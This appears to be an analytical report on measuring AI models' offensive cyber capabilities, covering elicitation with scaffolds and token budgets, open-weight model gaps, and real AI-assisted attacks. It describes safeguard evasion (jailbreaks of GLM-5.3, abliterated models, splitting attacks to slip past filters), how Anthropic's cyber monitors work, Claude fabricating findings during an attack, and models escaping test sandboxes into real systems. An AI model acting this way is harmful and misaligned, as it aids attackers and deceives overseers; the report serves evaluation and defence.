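Powerful open-weight models make this a serious argument. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), can build complete, working attacks on software by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but didn't work against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but others have found similar abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for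 a web browser to create working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

#### How far behind are open-weight models?

Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared open-weight and closed models for Epoch AI in October 2026. They used a version of Epoch AI's capability index that combines results from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

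| Model | Release | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between the leading closed models of March and April, six to seven months before the comparison. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests. The gap may also be larger for hacking than for other abilities. In May, Epoch AI estimated the average gap in general capability at four months.

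In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI measured the time between the release dates of comparable models, while Epoch AI measured back from the date of its comparison, so the two figures don't show whether the gap grew between July and October.

The strongest open-weight model is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November, five months after the release of Claude Mythos 5. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held, although attackers can now download a much more capable model than they could in July.

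#### Calculating the added risk

If we use test scores as a rough stand-in for risk, the added risk of a new model m is the difference between two baselines:

added risk(m) = B(m) − B(m₀)

Here m₀ is the available model with the highest baseline. Both terms depend on the public tools, so this objection makes good elicitation more important, because an evaluator now has to find the best tools for two models.

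Suppose an evaluator tests a new closed model and the best open-weight model, first with its own scaffold and then with the best public tool for each:

| | Evaluator's scaffold | Best public tool |
|---|---|---|
| New closed model | 60% | 72% |
| Best open-weight model | 55% | 58% |
| Added risk | 5 points | 14 points |

With the evaluator's own scaffold, the new model appears to add almost no risk beyond what attackers already have, but with the public tools the difference is much larger. An evaluator can also overstate the added risk. If the best public tool raised the open-weight model's score to 70%, the added risk would be only two percentage points.

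AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. If so, the true gap is a little smaller than its estimate, and a new closed model adds a little less risk than the estimate implies.

#### What a head start is worth

With a gap of about half a year, restricting a closed model only delays attackers, but the delay can be useful. According to Fasano and colleagues, organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before attackers had a comparable model. To create such a head start, the developer has to recognise the danger before release, and a test with poor tools could miss that danger.

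The objection is most convincing for a closed model that does worse than the best open-weight model when both have good tools. Attackers would have little reason to choose it, especially since open-weight models are often cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Evaluators could reasonably spend less effort on such a closed model.

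This argument is much less convincing for a new open-weight model. Its developer can't withdraw it or restore safeguards that users have removed, and its release raises the reference point for every later model. If six releases in a row each add four points, each developer can say that its model made little difference, yet attackers have gained 24 points. Evaluators can keep this total from being overlooked by reporting the baseline as well as the added risk, and by measuring the added risk against a fixed earlier date.

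## How far beyond the public tools can an attacker go?

An attacker who downloads a hacking framework can improve it, run it for longer or build new software around it. Improving an agent or running it longer can raise a model's score considerably for little money. In the known attacks by people who built their own systems, the software they wrote mostly coordinated ordinary tools and models. A test that only matches the public tools may therefore underestimate what attackers can do, and it goes out of date as tools improve.

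### Improving an agent for less than $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an attacker with a small computing budget could improve an ordinary agent. The attacker is assumed to be able to modify the scaffold and retrain the model, but to get no help from experts or a stronger model. Such help would make it hard to tell how much of the danger came from the model itself.

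Hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because success is usually obvious. For example, a message becomes readable once it is decrypted. An agent can therefore try many approaches and keep what works without a person checking each attempt.

The researchers started with an agent that combined Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with a public scaffold from New York University. They compared five ways of improving this agent.

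| Method | What changes | When the attacker pays for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The agent starts the same task again from the beginning | During the attack |
| Longer attempts | The agent may take more turns before it has to stop | During the attack |
| Prompt refinement | After a failure, the model writes advice for its next attempt | During the attack |
| Self-training | The attacker retrains the model on its own successes at practice tasks | Before the attack |
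| Workflow refinement | The model redesigns the scaffold and tests each design on practice tasks | Before the attack |

The main test used InterCode CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students. The researchers excluded ten unsolvable tasks and used 54 of the rest for practice and 36 for scoring.

They set a budget of eight GPU-hours, which is the work of four H100 processors (Nvidia chips for running AI models) in two hours. For less than $36, the best method raised the solve rate by more than 40%. This is a relative gain. The original agent solved 58% of the tasks in a single attempt, so a gain of 40% brings it to about 81%, which is 23 percentage points higher:

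58% × 1.4 ≈ 81%

On 36 tasks, that means solving about 29 instead of 21.

### Most of the gain came from trying again

Prompt refinement did best, but plain repetition came close. The averages below follow from the researchers' counts of failed tasks.

| Attempts per task | Solved by repetition, out of 36 | Solved with prompt refinement, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 27.1 | 28.0 |
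| 10 | 29.0 | 29.3 |

The model has no advice to follow on its first attempt, so refinement can't explain the difference in the first row. After ten attempts, the two methods differ by only a third of a task.

Each extra attempt also helped less than the last. After ten attempts per task, the agent had still failed seven of the 36, because some tasks were almost always too hard for it. With a 58% chance on each attempt at every task, it would have solved practically all of them.

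Longer attempts had a smaller effect. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 turns increased the average number of solved tasks from 17.3 to 20.9, and the gains stopped at 40 turns. The agent often got stuck. In one run, it repeated the same output from the fifth turn until it reached the 60-turn limit.

The evidence for self-training is mixed. Wei and colleagues report that retraining the model on only 33 successful attempts improved its results on new tasks. However, by their own count, the average number of failed tasks went from 16.2 before retraining to 16.8 after. Workflow refinement reduced it to 13.2.

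The 40% figure comes from easy tasks and a fairly weak model, so it shouldn't be applied to other tests. On Cybench, the same agent solved an average of 2 of the 40 tasks per attempt with 10 turns and 2.5 with 30 turns. A stronger model might gain much more on Cybench, or nothing if it already solves every task.

The experiment probably still underestimates what a real attacker could do, because its rules did not allow a person to read the logs, correct the agent's mistakes or give it a web browser.

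### Targets that allow only one attempt

Repetition works only if the attacker can start again after a failure. An attacker who copies a program to their own computer can attack it as often as they like, and Wei and colleagues call this kind of target non-stateful. They call a target stateful if each failure changes what the attacker can do next, as with a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords.

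On stateful targets, only the agent's first attempt counts, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which quickly uses up a small budget. Self-training took 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours. Each round of workflow refinement took about two GPU-hours and the final check took another 1.3, which left room for only three rounds. The gains were therefore largest on targets that allowed more than one attempt.

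Many attackers can get around this limit by attacking many sites that run similar software. An agent then gets something like repeated attempts, even if each site allows only one. The criminals who used Cairn against more than 1,200 online shops didn't need to break into any particular one. A spy who wants one ministry's files doesn't have that option, but may be able to practise on a copy of the ministry's software.

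Evaluators can cover both situations by reporting the success rate for a single attempt and for many. Wei and colleagues ask them, at a minimum, to increase the number of attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped.

### What a larger token budget buys

AISI looked for that point with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how they gave leading models 10 to 50 times the usual budget. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Each organisation used part of its own private collection of cyber tasks and compared models from November 2025 with older ones, without naming the models.

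Both generations of models solved more tasks with larger token budgets, but the newer generation gained more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability.

The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At the same rate, reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens per attempt.

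A single attempt is still cheap. At the 50-million limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's easier challenges cost less than $1 per run, most others cost up to $20, and a few cost nearly $100. Evaluations become expensive because evaluators run many tasks several times each.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If 20 attempts cost $10 each and four succeed, each success costs $50. The figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the agent spends more on attempts that have already gone wrong.

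AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success. That budget is a good guide to what a profit-seeking criminal would spend, but not to the most a model can do. An intelligence service that wants one particular network may spend far more.

### Which models benefit?

AISI's follow-up, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), names the models it covers. It analyses results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, again with 50 million tokens per attempt. The models range from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, to Claude Mythos Preview, released a year later. Five of them also attempted The Last Ones, a simulated network with 32 steps, with 100 million tokens each.

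The models made five attempts at each task and got immediate feedback on whether each submitted answer was right. When the text grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary. These methods are deliberately simple, so McFadyen and colleagues treat the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that tests with a fixed budget can increasingly underestimate new models, which make better use of long attempts. With a small budget, a new model may look only slightly better than the previous one, even if it would be far ahead with a large budget. They therefore want evaluators to publish a curve of performance against budget. The low end shows what an attacker with little money could do, and the high end is closer to what a government could afford.

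Other studies suggest that the benefit varies a lot between models. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an unnamed model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a larger budget barely helped it. Both budgets, 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, were far below AISI's. Still, the result shows that running out of tokens doesn't prove that a model was about to succeed.

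*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that most models it tested stopped improving on Cybench after about 50 tool requests per attempt, but DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving new tasks after more than 800. Attackers have already run this cheap model inside Cairn, so a test that stops after 50 requests could miss much of what the model can do for an attacker who lets it run longer.

Real attackers have already used far larger token budgets than evaluators. Vapor Panda's planning agents read 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion, which is 28 times AISI's 50-million-token limit for a capture-the-flag task and 14 times its 100-million-token limit for The Last Ones. The comparison is rough because an intrusion into a large organisation involves many tasks and several agents, but 50 million tokens is clearly not an extreme amount for a determined attacker.

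### GTG-1002: private coordination, public tools

Some attackers have gone beyond downloaded frameworks and built their own. The best-documented early case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group it detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

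The group's own software divided the attack into tasks for several copies of Claude Code, tracked progress and collected the results. Almost all the security tools were ordinary open-source software, which the attackers connected to Claude through MCP servers. Anthropic concludes that the group focused on integrating existing tools and did little to develop new ones.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. These figures measure effort, but the remaining 10–20% included the most important decisions, such as which organisations to attack and what data to take.

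Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. Private coordination software didn't solve this problem, so the operators had to check its results.

The state-sponsored group's lead over the public tools was probably short, since much of what it had to build for itself was available to download ten months later. HexStrike AI already offered security tools through MCP in August 2025, though it left most of the planning to the model. In July 2026, ARTEX let anyone coordinate several agents in an attack for free.

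### Google's automated attack

In November 2026, Google reported an attack system that needed no human direction once it was running. The system, which Google calls exploit_agent, turned newly published security fixes into attacks on websites that had not yet installed them (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google attributes it to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but has not named a group.

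The system was private, but it depended on public information. It ran on a mixture of leading commercial models and models on the attackers' own computers, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). Investigators found victims' data on the same server, mostly from French media, entertainment and education websites.

That data is good evidence that some attacks succeeded, but Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many. Without the number of victims or attempts, we can't compare exploit_agent with the public frameworks. "Fully automated" describes only the attacks, since people still built and set up the system.

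Google Threat Intelligence Group found public frameworks in other attacks. One attacker used a customised platform based on PentAGI to search for weaknesses in organisations across Asia. Customising a public framework is probably the easiest way to get beyond the public baseline, because the attacker starts with working software.

Building a new system can also be quick. CyberInsider reports an earlier Google finding, from September 2026, that a criminal used a multi-agent framework to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours.

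### BOSSAI: twelve agents and weak models

The third case shows that private software doesn't always give an attacker an advantage. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes a single operator in Taiwan who combined 12 agents with open-source hacking frameworks and targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including the theft of medical data.

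Commercial models helped build the system but refused to look for weaknesses or attack anyone, and Chinese open-weight models refused too. The operator then switched to locally run "abliterated" models, which had been altered to remove their refusals. These were less capable and made many mistakes.

The operator had also told the agents to work without asking questions. The agents produced more information than one person could handle, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task. Acronis presents the base as a valuable target that the operator lost by giving the agents too much autonomy.

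| | GTG-1002 | exploit_agent | BOSSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private part | Software that coordinated copies of Claude Code | System that turned security fixes into attacks | Network of 12 agents |
| Public part | Open-source security tools | Published security fixes | Open-source hacking frameworks |
| Models used to attack | Claude | Leading commercial models and local models | Altered local models |
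| Targets | About 30 organisations | Mainly French websites, number unknown | Hundreds of organisations |
| Known successes | A handful | Some, number undisclosed | Universities and emergency services |

Of the three, BOSSAI had the most elaborate known division of work but the weakest models. Its operator's experience agrees with the benchmark results, where the model usually mattered more than the framework. Evaluators who want to anticipate private attackers should therefore worry at least as much about refusals that fail as about secret software.

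We can't tell from these cases how good private software gets. Investigators found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and Anthropic could see GTG-1002 only because the group used Claude. A more careful group with its own models might have much better tools and remain unknown.

### How quickly a test result ages

New tools can make a model's test result out of date within months. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and PentestGPT v2 appeared in 2026. If an evaluator had tested the model on the XBOW tasks with a plain agent at release, the result would have been 31 points too low once PentestGPT v2 appeared.

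With Codex, the first result would have been only about five points too low. When the first test is more thorough, later tools improve on its result by less.

General conclusions about what AI can't do become outdated even faster, because new models appear as well. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models solved almost none of the company's hardest private tasks until mid-2025, but about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the improvement to a combination of better reasoning, training data and scaffolds, and warns against relying on the models' remaining weaknesses for lasting protection.

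Reports on real attacks can also go out of date within months. Google wrote in September that it had not observed fully autonomous attacks on real targets, and in November it described exploit_agent. The earlier statement may have been accurate when Google made it, but by then it was a poor basis for a decision.

Many developers test again only when they release a new model. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that six documented substantial new safety tests for major releases. Even those six could miss the effect of a new hacking framework that appears between releases.

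### How large should the safety margin be?

Developers can allow for later improvements by acting before a model reaches the score they consider dangerous. If they consider 50% dangerous and want a margin of 15 points, they would act at 35%. Some safety frameworks already include such a margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's plan to test more often, or change its alert threshold, if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. The review gave that developer only 25% for how it accounts for later improvements, partly because the developer didn't explain how it ensured the buffer was wide enough.

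The gains observed so far give a rough idea of the size:

| Improvement | Gain | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts with prompt refinement | About 23 points | A 32-billion-parameter model, school-level tasks |
| 50 million tokens instead of 10 million | About 8% of tasks newly solved | AISI's private tasks |
| PentestGPT v2 instead of a plain agent | 31 points | GPT-5.2, XBOW tasks |
| PentestGPT v2 instead of Codex | About 5 points | GPT-5.2, XBOW tasks, separate studies |

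Adding these numbers would count some gains twice, since repeated attempts and larger budgets both give the agent more chances. The right margin depends on what the test already included. If the evaluators ran a plain agent for a single short attempt, a margin of 20 to 30 points seems reasonable. If they used many attempts, a large budget and the best public tools, the score already includes most of these gains, and ten points might be enough to cover gains from the next framework. Both figures are rough guides, because a few experiments on fairly short tasks can't predict the gains on a real network.

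#### Turning points into months

A margin also buys a limited amount of time. Suppose a model scores 35%, the danger level is 50%, and each doubling of the token budget adds five points. An attacker then needs three doublings, or eight times as many tokens. If the price of tokens halves every six months, the same money buys that amount after 18 months:

(50 − 35) / 5 × 6 = 18 months

If a framework that adds ten points comes out one month after the model's release, only five points remain. One doubling covers them, so the model reaches the danger level six months after its release instead of 18. The evaluator should retest as soon as the framework appears, without waiting for the original date.

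The developer of a closed model can respond to a retest with worrying results by restricting access or strengthening safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, so its safety margin has to cover every improvement during the years people use the model.

A large margin also means restricting more models, which defenders then can't use. With a danger level of 50% and a margin of 30 points, a developer would have to restrict any model that scores 20% or more, including many that would never become dangerous. Better testing is often preferable to a wider margin, since AISI's long attempts cost about $10 each.

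#### When the score is zero

A margin in percentage points works badly for the hardest tasks. In early 2025, a developer that considered a score of 50% on Irregular's hardest tasks to be dangerous would have seen a margin of almost 50 points, but models passed that score before the end of the year.

A score near zero doesn't show how close a model is to success. Partial credit can help, as in The Last Ones, where evaluators count how many of the 32 steps an agent completes. An agent that regularly reaches step 28 scores zero if only a complete takeover counts, but one better tool might let it complete the last four.

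## What do developers and official evaluators test with today?

The safety margin a model needs depends on how thoroughly its developer tested it, which outsiders often can't tell. Recent reports from Anthropic and Amazon describe the software around the model for some of their cyber tests but not for others. None of their test descriptions names a public hacking framework, such as PentestGPT or Cairn. The testers may still have used such tools, since a report may mention only part of what they tried.

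### The settings of six tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports four tests of the model's ability to find or exploit software flaws. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes two practical tests of a less capable Amazon model.

| Model and test | Scaffold and tools | Budget per attempt | Attempts |
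|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, ExploitBench | Standard software from the benchmark's authors | 300 turns | Ten per flaw |
| Mythos 5.1, ExploitGym | Not stated | 2 or 6 hours | Not stated |
| Mythos 5.1, Firefox 147 | Not stated | Not stated | Five per type of crash |
| Mythos 5.1, OSS-Fuzz | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nova 2.0 Lite, Cybench | Cybench's own framework | Not stated | Not stated |
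| Nova 2.0 Lite, Hack The Box | Custom agent on Kali Linux with an MCP service | Not stated | Not stated |

Neither report gives a token budget for any of these tests, so we can't compare the effort behind them. A time limit is especially hard to interpret because the number of tokens it allows depends on how fast the model runs, which depends partly on the tester's hardware. In two hours, a single agent can write at most 360,000 tokens if its model produces 50 a second, and twice as many at 100 a second.

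### What the Mythos 5.1 scores measure

ExploitBench is the best documented of the four Anthropic tests. It gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches on the way to a complete attack. Anthropic ran the model on each flaw five times in a plain mode and another five times with software that prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped before fully succeeding.

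Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 milestones in the plain runs and 12.61 with the reminders, a gain of about 7%. A reminder is about the smallest possible change to a scaffold, and any attacker could add one. It works much like restarting Codex each time it gave up, which the ARTEMIS researchers didn't try. Across both modes, the model completed the whole attack in 222 of 410 runs (54%), so a better scaffold could still have raised the score.

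Anthropic used the benchmark authors' software, which gives every model the same tools, instead of software made for its own model. This makes it easier to compare models from different companies, but it isn't designed to show the most that a particular model can do. A company could test with both and report the scores side by side.

On the Firefox test, by contrast, even a perfect scaffold could add only two percentage points, because Mythos 5.1 already built a working attack in 245 of 250 trials (98%), up from 221 for Mythos 5. The test also leaves out several of the browser's protective layers, so 98% is not the success rate to expect against a real user's browser.

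The scaffold could matter most on OSS-Fuzz, an internal test in which the model must find its own flaw in up-to-date open-source software and turn it into the beginnings of an attack. The test set has about 830 starting points. Mythos 5.1 earned the top grade on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Claude Opus 5 on four. All three models found some flaw in about 79% to 80% of trials, so the improvement came in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. The card doesn't report the scaffold, budget or number of attempts for this test, so readers can't judge whether more effort would have produced many more top grades.

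ExploitGym tests models on 869 known vulnerabilities, and an AI judge checks whether each successful attack used the intended one. Anthropic had each model judge its own attacks, so a model could raise or lower its own score by judging too leniently or too strictly. If stronger models are also better judges, part of the difference between two models' scores could come from the judging. The benchmark's developers checked this kind of judge against experts' decisions, which reduces the problem.

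### "Safeguards off" is not the same as "no refusals"

Anthropic ran all four tests with safeguards off. The general-access version, Claude Fable 5.1, has safeguards that are separate from the model's own behaviour. A small program monitors the model's internal activity for signs of cyber work and passes suspicious conversations to another language model, which can block them. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then takes over on most of Anthropic's interfaces. Because the filters reacted consistently in the cyber tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them.

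A model can still refuse requests with the filters off, because it was trained to refuse some. Anthropic also makes "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards, but the card attributes its cyber results to Mythos 5.1 and gives no refusal rate for the four tests. Refusals can't have mattered much on Firefox, where the success rate was 98%. They could have mattered on OSS-Fuzz, although finding flaws in open-source code is common defensive work that a model has little reason to refuse.

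Models also differ in how readily they help. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared in one set of tests, and did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. The improvement in hacking scores probably comes mostly from greater skill, but separating skill from willingness would require refusal counts for the hacking tests themselves.

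Public frameworks are also relevant to testing the filters. Many of them divide an attack among several agents, as GTG-1002's private software did, and a filter that recognises a whole attack in one conversation might miss the same attack split into small pieces. Anthropic trained its cyber filters mainly on long agentic tasks because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse. Running several popular frameworks against the filters would directly test that training.

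### Amazon's custom agent

Krishna and colleagues tested Nova 2.0 Lite on practice networks from Hack The Box, including private challenges with no published solutions. Their agent ran on Kali Linux and reached the model through an MCP service, which the report doesn't name. It may have been HexStrike AI or a simpler MCP server for running commands, both of which Kali Linux distributes, or the testers may have written their own.

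In the test's three phases, the agent first worked alone, then received extra information about the scenarios it had failed, and finally worked with a person. The last phase resembles a real attack more closely than most benchmarks do, because operators such as Vapor Panda's also stepped in at important moments. The report gives no success rates for each phase, so readers can't tell how much the person improved the result.

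Nova 2.0 Lite scored up to 7.5% higher on Cybench than earlier Nova models, or three of the 40 tasks if the figure means percentage points. The gain came mainly on easy tasks, and in a mode that guides the model through smaller steps. Krishna and colleagues note that structured guidance generally helped the model. Many hacking frameworks also try to supply such guidance, so Nova is a good candidate for testing with several of them.

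The report is less convincing when it explains the model's failures. It describes the model in some web tasks as "focusing on legitimate assessment rather than pursuing aggressive exploitation methods", which presents a failure to break in as responsible behaviour. But the model may have been unable to break in. If it was able to and held back, the test didn't measure its ability. A rerun with refusals removed would distinguish between these explanations.

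Independent organisations reviewed Amazon's results on weapons of mass destruction and on automated AI research, but the report names no outside reviewer for the cyber results. Its conclusion that Nova 2.0 Lite is below Amazon's danger threshold is still plausible, because other models had long since solved the Cybench tasks that Nova failed, and attackers can download some models that are far stronger than Nova.

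### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

AISI gives models much larger budgets. In its tests of an early version of Claude Opus 5, each attempt at a simulated network could use up to 100 million tokens, according to onyxdigital's blog post *It was in the system card*, which cites Anthropic's July report on the model. Opus 5 took over all of The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, in eight of ten attempts.

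Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. Eight successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. But ten attempts are enough to detect large differences. GPT-5.5 had completed the same network in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If the two models were equally good, a gap this wide would appear by chance only about 2% of the time.

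AISI also has a separate set of short, expert-level tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of them and Mythos Preview 68.6%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 48.6%. The top two are close enough that a small difference in scaffold or budget could reverse their order.

A score of zero can be misleading, as it is for Cooling Tower, a test network that simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. No model had completed it when AISI tested GPT-5.5. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos failed on the ordinary office computers that come before the control system, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would attack the industrial equipment. An attacker who already had a stolen password for the office network might skip the part where the models got stuck. Evaluators could test this by starting some attempts halfway through.

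AISI depends on companies for early access. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had no part in the model's pre-release testing, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. The next model's system card, from November, again has a section on AISI's testing, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. That section is in the chapter on alignment, which covers whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so it may not cover hacking ability.

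### Irregular's private tasks

Because Irregular keeps its tasks secret, nobody outside can run a public framework on them to see whether it does better.

Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* lists the skills the company wants to measure, including choosing the right security tool and weighing its benefits and drawbacks. The list leaves out planning and the coordination of several agents because these aren't specific to cybersecurity. Irregular still monitors both in its evaluations and says that weak planning often holds AI systems back. Frameworks such as ARTEMIS mainly add planning and coordination, so a model with every skill on the list could fail a long attack with one scaffold and succeed with another.

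Each point on Irregular's chart of progress since 2024 averages the best models available at the time, but the researchers didn't use the same scaffold throughout. The rise on hard tasks in 2025 is probably too steep for scaffolds alone to explain, but the chart can't show how much they contributed. Rerunning an old model with the newest scaffold would give an estimate.

By spring 2026, the separate tasks had become too easy for the best model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved all of them. It also reports that GPT-5.5 solved more of the company's longer scenarios than GPT-5.4 did, at a lower cost per success. Those scenarios are now more useful than the separate tasks for judging whether better software would help.

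### What the rules ask for

The EU's code of practice asks for state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers and customers' expected use. It doesn't specify a scaffold or a token budget, so a company has to decide who the likely misusers are and what they can do.

The attacks of autumn 2026 show much of what a hacking test should include. Attackers ran Cairn and ARTEX, coordinated several agents at once, read more than a billion tokens in a single intrusion, and gave their agents stolen passwords. A single agent with 300 turns can reasonably test whether a model can exploit one flaw, but it doesn't match what those attackers did. A company could meet the rule with a private scaffold that performs better than these frameworks, though outsiders would need a comparison of the two to check that it does.

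Developers may also need to go beyond the standard test to reflect how customers are expected to use a model. OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but does more parallel computing on each request. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as a good guide to Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could affect the risk. Hacking is an obvious case for a separate test, because making extra attempts is one of the easiest ways to improve an agent's results.

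#### Anthropic's two tiers

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company complies with the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. It has two tiers for hacking ability. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known kinds of attack but still needs people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can carry out whole operations by itself, including developing new attack methods and adapting to stay in a system.

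The company placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and said the model was approaching Tier 2. A weak test can justify putting a model in Tier 1, since any real success counts. Ruling out Tier 2 requires stronger evidence, because the company has to show that the model can't do something even with good tools.

The four published tests are a poor fit for that question because they all concern flaws in single pieces of software, whereas Tier 2 concerns complete operations. AISI's simulated networks come closer, but AISI reportedly didn't test this model before release. Anthropic may have other internal evidence, and it applied extra safeguards to the public version despite the Tier 1 rating. But the strength of its statement that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability" depends on how thoroughly it looked.

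More broadly, Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards, thinks Anthropic collects data on other risk categories and then decides largely by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. For biology, he wants the company to say what higher score would have changed its decision. The same request makes sense for hacking, where it would also help to know which scaffold the model must use to reach that score.

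Under the framework, Anthropic hires outside evaluators who may test versions of a model with its harmlessness training, without it, or both. An evaluator with both versions can measure directly how much of a low score comes from refusals.

#### Amazon's threshold mentions public tools

Amazon's framework is the only one of these that defines its danger threshold relative to public tools. A model crosses the threshold if it enables a non-expert to find and exploit valuable flaws "beyond what is possible with existing public tools and research". To apply this definition, Amazon needs to know what a non-expert can already do with such tools.

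Krishna and colleagues compare Nova with older Amazon models and with a human baseline, and report a marginal improvement in cloud security testing. They give no result for existing public tools. The most direct test of Nova's contribution would compare two groups of non-experts on the same targets. Both groups would have the best public framework with a model that anyone can get, and one would also have Nova.

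The wording also makes the threshold rise over time. Whenever somebody publishes a better framework or open-weight model, a non-expert can do more without Amazon's help, so a new Amazon model has to be more capable to reach it. This is a sensible way to judge what one release adds, but it can hide the total effect of many small additions.

A rule might require companies to state which public tools they tried and when, or explain why they tried none. This would be better than naming particular frameworks, because the list would soon be out of date.

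### Strong tests need strong containment

Good elicitation gives a capable model real attack tools, removes its filters and lets it work for hours. If the test environment has a security gap, these choices make an accident more likely and more serious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

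Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. Irregular had built the test environments. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access switched on. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and treated the outside systems as part of the exercise.

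An instruction therefore cannot replace a barrier, and a false instruction may make matters worse. A model told that everything it can reach is part of the simulation has less reason to stop at a real company's system.

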